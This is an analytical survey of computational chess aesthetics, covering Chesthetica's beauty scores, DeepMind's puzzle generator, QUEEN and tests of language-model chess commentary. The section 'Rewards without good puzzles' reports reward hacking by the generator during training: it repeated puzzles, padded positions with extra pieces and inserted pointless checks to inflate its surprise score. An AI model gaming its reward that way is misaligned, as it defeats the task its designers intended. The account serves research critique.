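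Yudkowsky's argument has two gaps. It assumes that people can't identify the program's errors, but AlphaGo lost the fourth game after some plainly bad moves. Yudkowsky added a note that this partly invalidated the essay, and described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs". Also, if Black had several equally good moves in the second game, "it leads to a win" doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose P10. The reason may have been a tiny difference in the evaluations or an accident of the search, but a preference unrelated to winning could also affect such a choice.

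### Evidence that could separate the readings

In the fourth game, the admired move was Lee's move 78. Google gives it the same probability as move 37, one in ten thousand. Redmond called it "really brilliant", and Taylor (2016) wrote in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'* that it was probably the most talked-about move in the history of Go. AlphaGo answered with a mistake, which shows that it misjudged the position but not whether it had taste. It could only estimate who would win and which moves were likely, so its output could not have shown admiration.

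Any taste would therefore have to show up as a bias in those estimates. Researchers could collect positions that players find beautiful and plain positions to which a value network gives the same chance of winning, say 60 percent. They would then have a strong program play many games from each position. If it won 60 percent of the games from the plain positions but only 55 percent from the beautiful ones, the network would be overrating the beautiful positions by five percentage points. Yudkowsky's explanation predicts no bias that a person could forecast. Researchers would still need to rule out other causes of a bias, since beautiful positions may be more complicated and harder to evaluate.

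Testing the spectators would be easier. Researchers could show strong players unfamiliar moves without saying who played them or who won, and ask for a beauty rating at three points: on first sight, after the continuation, and after the result and the player's identity. The set should include moves that, like move 37, have a probability of one in ten thousand under a human-trained policy, but that turn out badly. If ratings rise when players see the continuation, the players are responding to how the stones work together. If ratings rise only when players hear that the move won, or that a famous program played it, much of the beauty comes from the move's reputation. Move 37 can't be used in this test because almost every strong player already knows it.

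## Programs built to score or compose beautiful positions

AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, so any beauty in its moves was a by-product. Some programmers have aimed at beauty more directly, by writing rules to score it or by training networks to compose positions that players will admire. These programs can match human taste better than a value function does, but much of that taste may come from the people who chose the rules, the examples and the positions to publish.

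### Chesthetica's score

Iqbal, a computer scientist and club-level player, built a program called Chesthetica to score the beauty of chess problems in which White forces checkmate in three moves. A perfect value function would give all these positions +1, so it can't distinguish between them. In *Can computers be made to appreciate beauty?* (Iqbal, 2009), he explains that he collected principles of beauty from chess books and wrote a formula for each, using simple quantities such as distances on the board, the number of pieces and their conventional values. Earlier programs had typically awarded a fixed number of points for each feature, however well or badly the problem used it.

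Chesthetica scores seventeen features. Some are general, such as economy and the sacrifice of material, and others are tactical themes, such as pins and forks. The program originally added up all seventeen scores. *A computer program to identify beauty in problems and studies* (Iqbal, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2012) adapted it to endgame studies. The new version adds up only the five highest scores (with a probability of 20 percent) or the six highest (80 percent).

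| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 0.45 |
| Distance travelled | 0.40 |
| Economy | 0.32 |
| Pin | 0.25 |
| Fork | 0.18 |
| Paradox | 0.10 |
| Double check | 0.08 |

The double check no longer counts. The five highest results add up to 1.60 and the six highest to 1.70, so the problem usually scores 1.70 and averages 0.2 × 1.60 + 0.8 × 1.70 = 1.68.

Iqbal and his co-authors kept the random element because it gave the best experimental results, and they liken it to personal taste. But a random choice that ignores the position can't contain any information about its beauty. The random scores add no information about the problem beyond their average of 1.68, so over many trials the average should match human ratings at least as well as they do. The improvement was probably luck, or depended on which fixed rules they compared it with. The choice between five and six features also can't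 be the only random step, because Iqbal reports scores of 1.679, 1.699 and 1.639 for one problem on three runs, and a choice between two sums could produce only two different scores.

*The relevance of universal metrics in relation to human aesthetic perception* (Iqbal, 2010) argues that feature weights need not come from a set of rated examples, because people partly judge beauty by "universal metrics" within the game. But the formulas still contain weights, chosen by the person who wrote them. If the formula for distance can reach 1 and the formula for pins only 0.3, a long move counts for more than a pin.

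### How well it agrees with people

Chesthetica's scores for three-move checkmates correlated positively with the average ratings players gave in an online survey with hundreds of respondents. The team could not afford a large panel for endgame studies, so two of its members, the study expert Harold van der Heijden and the strong player Matej Guid, rated 30 composed studies and 30 similar sequences from real games. Chesthetica's scores correlated positively with each man's ratings and more strongly with the average of the two.

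Mixing compositions with real games makes such a correlation easier to get. Suppose raters give the compositions an average of 7 and the game sequences an average of 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. A program whose scores separated compositions from real games, but not good compositions from bad ones, would then have a correlation of about 0.71 with the ratings. Chesthetica gives compositions higher scores than real games on average. All 145 problems in Iqbal's later comparison were compositions, which may be one reason the program's scores did not correlate with the judges'. Another may be that the judges disagreed with each other, since the correlations between pairs of them ranged only from −0.04 to 0.12.

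Iqbal's explanation is that the program scores different qualities from those the judges look for. He distinguishes "visual appeal", which a player can enjoy quickly, from "depth appeal", which takes analysis. His example of visual appeal is a finish from 1893 in which White sacrifices the queen, checks twice with a knight, sacrifices a rook, and checkmates with the other rook on the fifth move. In his example of depth appeal, a study by Didukh and Hornecker, White first pushes a pawn to g6 and makes Black capture it. The reason appears on move 17, when White can draw only because Black's last pawn stands on h6 instead of h7. Chesthetica is better suited to visual appeal, as one would expect from its formulas for sacrifices and forks.

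The distinction is plausible, but it makes the program hard to refute. Chesthetica scored the Saavedra study lower than its fame would suggest, and Iqbal and colleagues took this as a sign that the study is less beautiful than people think, partly because its main line isn't fully forced. They may be right, but if agreement with people supports the program and disagreement shows that people are judging something else, no rating could count against it.

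The problem becomes more serious when someone uses the score to study people. Iqbal compared checkmates from 1,069 games between women with the same number between men and concluded that the women's were less beautiful. Smerdon, in *Do women play less beautiful chess?*, asks how anyone knows that Chesthetica measures beauty. He also points out that the comparison did not account for playing strength. Strong players usually resign before checkmate but may let an opponent deliver an especially pretty one, so the checkmates in their games are a selected sample. Iqbal's defence, in ChessBase's *Women and beautiful chess*, refers to the earlier correlation with human ratings. That correlation concerns how people rate sequences and doesn't answer the objection about which games reach checkmate.

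### Problems made from random positions and photographs

Chesthetica also composes problems, but it doesn't do so by searching for a high aesthetic score. Iqbal, in *Chesthetica*, compares the scoring model to an art critic, whose knowledge doesn't make them a painter. To compose, the program places pieces at random or according to where they usually stand in human problems. An engine then checks for a forced checkmate, and further filters enforce conventions of good composition, such as not starting with a check.

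With two composition conventions, Iqbal got only 888 chess problems from 60,000 attempts, and with three he got 632. Their average beauty scores were 2.21 and 2.27, and a third set, with four conventions, averaged 2.15. The standard deviations were nearly 0.5, so the conventions hardly affected beauty as Chesthetica measures it.

Iqbal, Guid and colleagues (2015), in *The Digital Synaptic Neural Substrate*, used numbers to describe chess problems, paintings, photographs and music. For a chess problem, these included how many pieces it had. Their program combined the numbers from two objects and used the results to guide the composition of new chess problems. For example, if one object had a value of 6 and the other a value of 7, the program calculated the difference, 1, and the sum 6/7 + 7/6, about 2.02. Combining games between weak players with photographs of people led to problems at least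 as good as those based on published compositions.

Iqbal and his co-authors do not settle why this works. The numbers may mainly supply variety, in which case a random number generator might do as well as a photograph. The quality would then come from the engine's check and the later filters, with little from the "inspiration" itself.

The program's problems have had a mixed reception. Iqbal's *A Computer Composes A Fabled Problem* (2017), about a problem with four knights against a queen, cites upvotes from an online community as evidence that people like many of them. A reader of the news site ChessBase complained that the problems were 170 years behind real chess composition. The site replied that people had once said similar things about chess-playing programs. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a composing program can't prove its critics wrong by beating them, as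 a playing program could.

### Chess.com's brilliant moves

Many people have seen the word "brilliant" on Chess.com, a playing site that labels the moves in its users' games. Yang and Tuzhilin noted that the site requires a good sacrifice for that label. A program can apply this kind of rule by using an engine evaluation to confirm that the move is good and a count of material to confirm that the player gave something up.

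Marshall's queen move would meet this requirement, but so would many sacrifices that a strong player finds routine. Karpov's bishop move, which closed a file and gave up nothing, would not meet it, and neither would the promotion to a rook in the Saavedra study. Players often see the label when they review a game, so it may also influence which moves they call brilliant. Their annotations would then be less reliable as an independent standard for researchers.

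### Google DeepMind's puzzle generator

A rule that requires only a sacrifice does not account for surprise. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that tries to measure surprise and then trains a network to produce more surprising puzzles.

A standard notation describes a chess position in one line of text. A network with 200 million parameters was trained on 4.4 million Lichess puzzles to predict each character of that line from the ones before it. It composes a position by producing one character at a time until the line is complete. About 99 percent of its positions were legal, but few made good puzzles.

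To count as a puzzle, a position first has to have a single solution. Stockfish estimates the winning chances *w* after the best move and after the second-best one, and the position passes if

*w*(best move) − *w*(second-best move) ≥ 0.5

The winning chances come from the Lichess formula for centipawns, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Best move | Second-best move | Difference in *w* | Single solution? |
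|---|---|---|---|
| Five pawns ahead (0.73) | Level (0) | 0.73 | Yes |
| Five pawns ahead (0.73) | Two pawns ahead (0.35) | 0.37 | No |
| Level (0) | Five pawns behind (−0.73) | 0.73 | Yes |

The last row describes the situation in Réti's study, where one move saves the game. The test is stricter for forced checkmates, where the solver must have no other mating line at any turn.

The second test is for counter-intuitiveness. The researchers let Stockfish search deeper and deeper and record the critical depth *d*, the depth at which it first finds the move that it finally prefers. Depth is roughly the number of single moves the engine looks ahead. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, a follow-up study, write the score as

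*r* = 0.8 × *d*/50 − 0.1 × *v*/9

where *v* is the conventional value of any piece the move captures. The position passes if *r* is above 0.1.

| First move of the solution | Smallest critical depth that passes |
|---|---|
| Captures nothing | 7 |
| Captures a rook | 10 |
| Captures a queen | 13 |

The penalty for captures makes sense because people usually consider captures first. The score resembles the gap that Zaidi and Guerzhoy found between strong and weak engines' ratings of brilliant moves, except that here one engine gives both ratings. But a shallow search is a poor model of a person because it can find short combinations that many players would miss, so a startling checkmate in three moves may fail the test. Three well-known checkmate patterns disappeared from the trained generator's puzzles because no training example with those patterns had passed.

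### Eighty-four examples of surprise

The weights 0.8 and 0.1 came from human choices. The researchers collected 39 positions with an appealing counter-intuitive solution and 45 without one. The positions came from Lichess, early outputs of the generator, and books, including those by Avni and by Levitt and Friedgood. The researchers then tried many combinations of engine statistics and weights, looking for a score that ranked the 39 good examples above the others.

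The researchers measured success by average precision. At each good example in the ranking, they calculated the share of good examples up to that point, then averaged these shares. If the order is good, bad, good, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A random order would give about 0.46 for the 84 tuning examples and 0.51 for the 41 held-out test examples.

| Statistics in the score | 84 tuning examples | 41 test examples |
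|---|---|---|
| Single solution only | 0.477 | 0.379 |
| Simple move features and final search results | 0.662 | 0.549 |
| Also Stockfish's progress during the search | 0.728 | 0.740 |
| Also AlphaZero's progress during the search | 0.748 | 0.736 |

Adding AlphaZero's progress improved the ranking of the tuning examples but not of the test examples, so the researchers left it out. A difference of 0.004 on 41 positions is too small to favor either version, and because they used the test examples to choose between the versions, 0.740 is probably slightly too high. Critical depth alone also reached 0.74, so the rest of the formula contributed very little.

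On the tuning examples, the statistics that tracked AlphaZero's search were no better than a random order when the researchers used them alone. One might have expected them to help, because AlphaZero's policy is the closest thing in the system to a player's first impression, and a move could seem surprising when the policy gives it a low probability and search then favours it. Perhaps the policy is too good, or too unlike a person's first impression, to show what people will find surprising. Maia's policy might do better, and Feng and colleagues suggest trying it.

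### From the reward to better puzzles

Next, the researchers trained the generator by reinforcement learning. An automatic check gave a reward to each position the generator produced, and training made the rewarded positions more likely. The reward was 1 for a legal position that passed both tests, 0 for any other legal position, and −2 for an illegal one.

A diversity filter withheld the reward from repeats. A new position had to differ from earlier successful ones by at least six edits to its notation, or roughly six pieces, and its solution had to begin differently. The filter also rejected positions that were too predictable for the network. A penalty for moving too far from the original network kept the positions similar to those in real games.

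| Source | Positions that pass both tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Lichess games | 0.03% |
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 0.22% |
| Best of the other networks trained on Lichess puzzles | 0.40% |
| Lichess puzzles | 2.1% |
| Generator after reinforcement learning | 2.5% |

After training, the generator produced about 25,000 successes per million positions, up from about 2,200. The share of positions with a single solution stayed near 20 percent, so nearly all of the gain was in counter-intuitiveness. Among positions with a single solution, the proportion that also passed the test for counter-intuitiveness rose from fewer than 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 8.

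Puzzles that pass the tests are not necessarily enjoyable. Across about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the counter-intuitiveness score had a correlation of 0.34 with difficulty ratings but only 0.02 with popularity among users.

### Rewards without good puzzles

The filters exist because the generator earned the reward in easier, unintended ways during early training, which researchers call reward hacking. In the first runs, it repeated one successful puzzle, which raised the reward almost to its maximum, and later produced mostly illegal positions. When the researchers added a stronger bonus for variety, the generator filled the board with dense clusters of pieces, which were statistically varied but unappealing as puzzles.

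Comparing the arrangements of pieces stopped exact repeats, but the generator then changed pieces that had nothing to do with the solution. The positions looked different but contained the same trick, so the filter also has to compare solutions. The generator also raised its reward by adding extra pieces. More than 30 percent of the puzzles came to include impossible-looking armies, such as one with three knights. The researchers then gave no reward to any position with more pieces of a kind than a normal starting set, which reduced the share to about 5 percent.

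One trick was to let the losing side give a series of pointless checks. Stockfish has to search through them before it finds the solution, which raises the critical depth, the measure of surprise, but a person would regard them as a nuisance. The critical depth had ranked the 84 examples fairly well, but it became a worse guide once training produced positions specifically to increase it. Any beauty score used as a reward could have the same problem, including one based on a successful probe.

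### Selecting for beauty afterwards

The reward does not measure beauty. Feng and colleagues added a measure of it later using theme detectors, which are short programs that check a solution for patterns such as a sacrifice, a promotion to a lesser piece or an attacking retreat. Many of the patterns come from two books, one by Levitt and Friedgood and the other by Avni.

The researchers found that the themes were about as common in the generator's positions as in Lichess puzzles. They describe this as an emergence of aesthetics, but the result is more modest than that phrase suggests. The generator had learned from Lichess puzzles and was penalized for departing from them, so the themes could be expected to persist.

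The detectors also recognised patterns more easily than good uses of them. One marked a rook move as an attacking retreat when the rook was only preventing checkmate. They also wrongly flagged a bishop that retreated because it was under attack. The researchers corrected these cases but could not find a rule for deciding whether a theme was central to a puzzle.

In *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) report generating about four million positions, ranking them by the reward and running the detectors. Human reviewers then looked through the top 50 for each theme and picked a few for a booklet.

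Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. Every puzzle had to pass the tests for a single solution and for counter-intuitiveness, and the four groups had the same mix of themes. Numbers after ± are standard deviations.

| Source | Realism | Difficulty | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.74 ± 0.45 | 2.60 ± 0.33 | 2.39 ± 0.39 | 2.22 ± 0.30 | 2.05 ± 0.20 |
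| Lichess | 2.53 ± 0.41 | 2.41 ± 0.34 | 1.70 ± 0.20 | 1.49 ± 0.17 | 1.70 ± 0.18 |
| Generator, automatic choice | 2.28 ± 0.38 | 2.59 ± 0.24 | 2.10 ± 0.37 | 1.96 ± 0.19 | 1.98 ± 0.19 |
| Booklet, human choice | 2.59 ± 0.33 | 2.39 ± 0.15 | 2.48 ± 0.25 | 2.56 ± 0.24 | 2.12 ± 0.20 |

The booklet puzzles were rated highest for creativity, fun and counter-intuitiveness. If the standard deviations describe differences between the eight raters, the standard error of the booklet's lead over the books is about 0.16 for creativity and 0.14 for fun. The 0.09 lead in creativity could then easily be due to chance, but the 0.34 lead in fun is more convincing.

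The automatically chosen puzzles are a better test of the generator. They beat the Lichess puzzles for creativity and fun but fell short of the books. They were also the least realistic of the four groups, although the paper's text ranks them above the Lichess puzzles for realism. The selection also put the books at a disadvantage by leaving out any composition that Stockfish solves quickly, however much people like it.

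### Two rooks for a diagonal

The team sent the booklet to Avni, to Levitt and to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler. All three praised one puzzle. In it, White's king is exposed on f2 and the queen is out of play on a7, but White's two rooks are close to Black's king and protect each other.

| Move | White | Black | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rook to g6, check | Pawn takes the rook | Both rooks are now unprotected |
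| 2 | Queen to a1 | King takes the other rook | The queen has reached the long diagonal |
| 3 | Queen to f6, check | King to g8 | |
| 4 | Bishop to h6 | | White threatens checkmate on g7 |

Black can also take the rooks in the other order, which leads to the same position. Either way, White gives up ten points in Shannon's count for no material in return. The rook's first move clears the diagonal from a1 to h8, and the queen then moves back six squares to use it. From a1 the queen also guards d4, where Black's queen could otherwise give check. White would throw away the win on the fourth move by taking the tempting pawn on g6 with check.

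The reward measures only part of what the experts admired in the puzzle. The first move captures nothing and its purpose takes time to appear, so the critical depth reflects some of the surprise. But the experts also admired the queen's long retreat and the way it attacks and defends at once. The reward doesn't measure geometry or whether a piece does two jobs. Levitt mentioned the paradox of the sacrifice, its limited depth and the geometry of the queen move, all categories from his own book. Sadler found the retreats typical of engines and hard for people to spot.

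The experts were generally positive about the booklet, but they found some of the puzzles trivial and others unrealistic. They also felt that the puzzles lacked the complexity of traditional endgame studies. Levitt thought the endgame positions were not yet good enough to win prizes, though one came close. He suggested that a composer might add a move or two at the start of that one, with a paradoxical sacrifice. Sadler loses interest when pieces are clearly misplaced or when a complicated solution wins only a pawn.

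Veeriah and colleagues report that the three experts rarely agreed on which puzzles were the most compelling. Apart from the rook sacrifice, they highlighted eight puzzles, each chosen by only one of them. This somewhat exaggerates their disagreement, because three people could like the same twenty puzzles and still name different favourites. Having all three rate every puzzle would have given a better estimate of how much they agreed.

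Sadler's favourites included a combination he had never seen before. White gives up a rook on d8, Black's queen takes it, and a pawn takes the queen and becomes a knight. The knight threatens a smothered checkmate, in which the king's own pieces block its escape. Black can avoid the checkmate, so much of the beauty is in moves that are not played, and Sadler regretted that White still has to work for the win.

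### Puzzles on request

In September 2026, Selkee and colleagues from Aalto University and Google DeepMind released a chess position generator that uses a diffusion model. The model starts with every character of the position hidden and fills them in gradually, in any order. A user can ask for themes such as a fork, or fix part of the board and let the model complete the rest. In one demonstration, the researchers specified a castled black king and a bishop sacrifice on h7, and the model produced three different positions in which that sacrifice was the best move.

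Having the model predict the best move along with the position raised the share of positions with a single solution from 39.2 to 43.7 percent. The researchers then tried reinforcement learning in two ways.

| Version | Single solution | Of these, counter-intuitive | Pass both tests | Single solution and requested themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.7% | 0.93% | 0.41% | 22.4% |
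| First run | 38.0% | 2.23% | 0.85% | 16.4% |
| Main run | 66.2% | 0.36% | 0.23% | 42.3% |

The main run nearly doubled the share of positions that matched a request, but the share of counter-intuitive puzzles fell by almost half. The first run doubled the share of counter-intuitive puzzles, but its solutions became less varied and training eventually collapsed.

The difference probably comes partly from the rewards. A position that passed the filters earned 10*r* in the first run and 1 + 20*r* in the main run, where *r* is the counter-intuitiveness score. If the solution captures nothing, an easy position that Stockfish solves at depth 1 has an *r* of 0.016, and a harder one that it solves at depth 7 has an *r* of 0.112. The harder position therefore earned seven times as much as the easy one in the first run (1.12 against 0.16), but about two and a half times as much in the main run (3.24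 against 1.32). Easy positions are far more common, so a generator can do well under the main run's reward by making many of them. The runs also differed in other ways, including how the researchers chose the themes and whether they specified part of the best move.

The study has no human ratings, so its numbers measure only control and difficulty. The researchers hand-picked the puzzles on the paper's first page for the elegance of their solutions.

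### How much of the taste was human

All of these systems depend on human taste. Iqbal wrote formulas for features that chess authors had praised. DeepMind's researchers chose the themes and the examples of surprise, and reviewers chose the positions for the booklet. Two of the three experts who judged the booklet, Avni and Levitt, had written books that supplied examples and themes. Their praise is still informative because the positions were new and they could have found them dull, but it partly shows that the system can find more of what they had already said they liked.

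The eight players' ratings roughly show how much the human choice added. The automatically chosen puzzles scored 0.40 higher than the Lichess puzzles for creativity and 0.47 higher for fun. The booklet scored higher still, by another 0.38 for creativity and 0.60 for fun. The reviewers' choice may therefore have contributed about as much as the generator did, but the two steps aren't strictly comparable because the booklet also drew on other versions of the system.

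Iqbal says it doesn't matter to him whether a computer "knows" that what it finds is beautiful. This is reasonable for a player who wants good problems from a collection of millions, because a program can filter them usefully without having taste of its own. The same goes for DeepMind's generator.

To show that the generator is a better source of beauty than ordinary games, the researchers would need to have Lichess puzzles selected in the same way as those in the booklet. Reviewers who didn't know the source could look through the top 50 for each theme in both collections and choose the same number from each. If players then rated the two selections equally, the booklet's advantage over Lichess would have come from the reviewers' choices. To test the measure of surprise in a similar way, researchers could tune the weights on one expert's favourites, then compare how well the score and that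 expert's own ratings predict a second expert's favourites.

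## What language models say about beautiful moves

A value network outputs a number, and DeepMind's puzzle generator outputs a position. A language model can write that a move is beautiful and give reasons. When a person says this, listeners usually take it as a sign that the person liked the move. But a language model learns by predicting the next word in text that includes a great deal of human writing about chess, so it could produce the same remark without anything comparable to liking the move.

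### Where the words could come from

The simplest source of a language model's praise for a move is human annotation. Many books and websites praise the Saavedra study, so a model that has learned to recognise it can repeat the praise. A model may not need to recognise a specific position, because annotators often admire queen sacrifices and it could learn to write "beautiful" after any of them.

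A model might also praise the move because it has worked out that promoting to a rook avoids stalemate, that no other move wins, and that people tend to admire such moves. Its praise would then be a conclusion about chess and human taste, which it could reach without finding the move beautiful itself.

Finally, the praise could come from an internal response. This would be a state in the model's activations that depends on the qualities people find beautiful and affects the model's wording in ways that stock phrases and analysis don't explain.

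A remark supports one of these explanations over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose a model that can recognise beauty would praise the Saavedra study 95 percent of the time, and a model that only repeats what it has read would do so 90 percent of the time. The praise would then hardly favour either explanation. Famous positions are therefore among the worst tests of whether a model has taste.

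### How well language models play

A model can base its praise of a move on analysis only if it can analyse the position. In November 2026, *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, by Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, ranked 39 language models on their play against one another in ten games, including chess, which they played 8,838 times. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first in chess and overall. Its overall rating is 197 points above that of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it would be expected to score about 76 percent of the available points in matches between them. The ratings compare the models only with each other, so they aren't equivalent to human ratings.

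*Game Arena* (2026), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, a popular opening for Black. The models came from five different companies, so their shared preference more likely reflects how often the opening appears in the text they learned from than taste.

### A language model connected to Leela

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) describe QUEEN, a system they released in October. A Leela network processes the position, and a general language model with 3 billion parameters writes the explanation. Extra layers between the two let the language model draw on activations from every layer of Leela's network as it produces each word.

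The researchers first trained these extra layers on questions that a program can check, such as which pieces can give check. The hardest questions were about the position after as many as eight further moves, and the system answered 96 percent of them correctly. It then trained on about 8,600 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and went through seven rounds of improvement:

1. QUEEN explains a position and names three promising moves.
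2. It explains the position that follows each of those moves.
3. Another language model combines the three explanations into a new one for the original position.
4. Stockfish compares the main lines of the old and new explanations at the first move where they differ. The researchers discard the new explanation if its move is illegal or worse.
5. QUEEN trains on the explanations that remain.

This applies AlphaZero's training method to language. QUEEN's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster is rated 2,730 in blitz.

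Bhaskar and colleagues tested the explanations by using Stockfish to check the predicted continuation move by move. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the prose from 1 to 5. The two middle columns cover 1,000 positions from human games.

| Model | Rating | First move not a mistake | No mistake in the whole line | Use of chess concepts | Fluency |
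|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2,697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | Lost every game | 38.8% | Not tested | 2.16 | 4.94 |

QUEEN clearly chooses better first moves than the general models. Its lead over Gemini on whole lines is less certain, because the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points. Each rating is also based on only 32 games, and stronger general models have appeared since.

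Fluency is almost useless as a sign of chess ability. C1-4B, a small language model trained on chess, lost all 32 of its games but scored higher than QUEEN for fluency.

QUEEN's weakest score is for its use of chess concepts. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own explanations the top score here, so it may have favoured its own style, but QUEEN's training also gives good reason to expect the weakness. Stockfish checks the moves but nothing checks the reasons given for them, so QUEEN can learn a false description that accompanies a good move. One of the paper's sample explanations describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", a common phrase in chess writing, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

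The written reasons may also have little influence on the choice of move. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN copies Leela's preferred move and then adds a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose Leela's favourite only 46 percent of the time. This is good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show that the reasons led to the choice. Showing that would require altering the reasons and seeing whether the move changed.

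The team also trained a version that began with explanations assembled from templates. A program measured how each move changed the terms of Stockfish's old hand-designed evaluation, then printed up to three effects, such as "centralizes the black knight". A programmer could easily add a template that printed "a beautiful sacrifice" whenever a player gave up material and kept a winning position. The remark would be informative about the position, but no one would take it as a sign of taste.

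### Sound moves and false reasons

*Hallucinations on the Board* tests explanations more directly by splitting each comment into small claims and checking them with chess software. Without help from such software, GPT-5.4 made false claims 22.0 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 20.8 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.8 percent. With it, the rates fell to 9.2, 13.4 and 7.5 percent.

The models were much worse at recognising bad moves. Of 265 moves that people had played or might well play, 41 were clear mistakes. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but its reported score implies that only 5 of those were clear mistakes. Criticising 39 moves at random would catch about 6. With access to Stockfish, GPT-5.4 caught all 41. People tend to go wrong in many of the positions tested, so the models might do better in ordinary games. Still, if a model's criticism is no better than chance, its praise for a daring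 sacrifice may be no better either.

Engine access helped less with the ideas behind the moves. Expert annotators had listed the important points in 125 positions. GPT-5.4 mentioned about 44 percent of them with or without an engine, and no model mentioned more than 61 percent. A model can therefore learn from an engine that a move is strong and still miss what a strong player would admire in it.

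Language models are also unreliable at judging each other's chess comments. The study collected 264 comments in which at least half of the checkable claims were false. An earlier method, in which a language model grades comments, gave 40 percent of them a high score for relevance.

### Tests for memorisation

Good results on puzzles may not require much understanding either. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a network with only 25 million parameters, on 13.4 million positions, each paired with its best move. KinGPT learned no explanations and can only choose moves. On puzzles that Tang had kept out of its training data, it found 70.3 percent of first moves, compared with a reported 53.6 percent for C1-4B, which is about 160 times as large. The two models were tested on different samples of puzzles from the same 20 themes, and they scored about the same on sacrifices.

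Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained language models, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. KinGPT solved new puzzles, so it had learned patterns that apply to other positions and had not just memorized answers. Its results show that a model can score well without being able to explain anything, but they don't show how the larger models reach their answers.

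Tang also warns against treating a model's written reasoning as an account of how it chose a move. C1-4B's training rewarded only the final move, not the reasoning. Tang cites experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues in which models trained on irrelevant or incorrect reasoning were as accurate as before, or more so. This is a good reason to doubt the claim in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the models' "thoughts" reveal strategic reasoning because they mention familiar concepts such as pawn structure. The concepts may have guided the move, or the model may have mentioned them because chess players usually do.

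### Imitating eight experts

In an August 2026 study, *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nie, Badrinath and colleagues used language models to judge how good and how enjoyable puzzles are. They had trained a system to recommend puzzles to Chess.com users and wanted to compare its choices with the site's own. Eight strong players, including two grandmasters, each rated 30 puzzles, 12 of which were the same for everyone.

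The researchers then built eight judges from a language model, one to imitate each expert. They used six of the shared puzzles as possible examples for the prompt and the other six to check the results. A program tried different selections of examples and kept the one that best reproduced the expert's ratings. Each judge received the rating guidelines, the expert's playing strength, the strength of the intended solver, a text diagram of the board and the puzzle's first move.

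The judges rated the new system's puzzles 70.3 out of 100 for fun, compared with 65.6 for Chess.com's. The difference in quality ratings, 71.3 against 69.8, was small enough to be due to chance. Nie and colleagues call the findings preliminary because the scores come from language models tuned on a small number of expert ratings, and they say people still need to evaluate the system directly.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the judges' ratings. The paper doesn't report how closely the judges matched their experts on puzzles outside the tuning set. The judges also didn't see the solutions, whereas the experts had tried to solve each puzzle before rating it. If beauty belongs to a whole move-set, a judge that can't find the solution must rely mostly on how the position looks. The judges' difficulty and fun ratings rose by almost the same amount (4.78 and 4.77 points), so they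 may have treated harder puzzles as more fun.

The experts also disagreed with one another, which gave the judges an uncertain target. For two puzzles whose ratings the paper prints in full, three experts rated the first higher for quality, three rated the second higher and two rated them equally. Veeriah and colleagues found similar disagreement among the reviewers of DeepMind's booklet. Imitating each expert separately is a sensible response. But when experts rated fun, they were judging whether players at a certain level would enjoy the puzzle, not whether they had enjoyed it themselves, so even a perfect imitation would reproduce one person's guess about other people's enjoyment.

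### Separating taste from repetition

A better test would use unpublished positions. Composers could write new studies and publish them only after the models had rated them, so that no model could repeat existing praise. Tang, and Bhaskar and colleagues, each kept their test positions out of their training data, but they tested the choice of moves, not judgements of beauty.

As in a test of a probe, the positions should come in pairs matched for strength and difficulty but not for beauty. If a model with some grasp of human taste would be right 80 percent of the time, then eight correct answers out of ten are about seven times as likely from that model as from one that guesses. This is much stronger evidence than a model's praise for a famous study. Bhaskar and colleagues used their 1,000 positions with several nearly equal moves only to compare QUEEN's choices with Leela's, but these positions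 would also be a good source of pairs matched for strength.

A model's preference also means little if it changes when the question is reworded. Researchers could test this by reversing the order of the two options, swapping the colours, or asking which move is duller. A model that picked the first option 80 percent of the time, regardless of content, would name the same move in both orders only 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Tang ran a related test on how models choose moves. Adding a statement of who was winning to the prompt cut one older model's rate of legal moves from 19.3 to 3.1 percent and raised another's from 5.5 to 20.0 percent. Newer models are probably more consistent.

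Stability alone isn't enough, because a model that praises every queen sacrifice is perfectly stable. A model's reasons should also change when the position does. In the Saavedra study, adding a black pawn on h7 removes the stalemate, since Black can still move the pawn. Promoting to a queen then wins easily, so there is no reason to promote to a rook. A model that still praises the rook promotion for avoiding stalemate is repeating text from its training data. Razlighi and colleagues changed positions in this way to test their picture models, but those models give no reasons.

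Researchers can also test whether a description fits the particular game. *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a chess model that follows written descriptions of style, compares how well the model predicts moves when given the right description, one from another game, or none. Players could test praise in a similar way by trying to match each explanation to one of several positions, since generic compliments would fit them all equally well. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) similarly judges descriptions by their usefulness rather than their wording.

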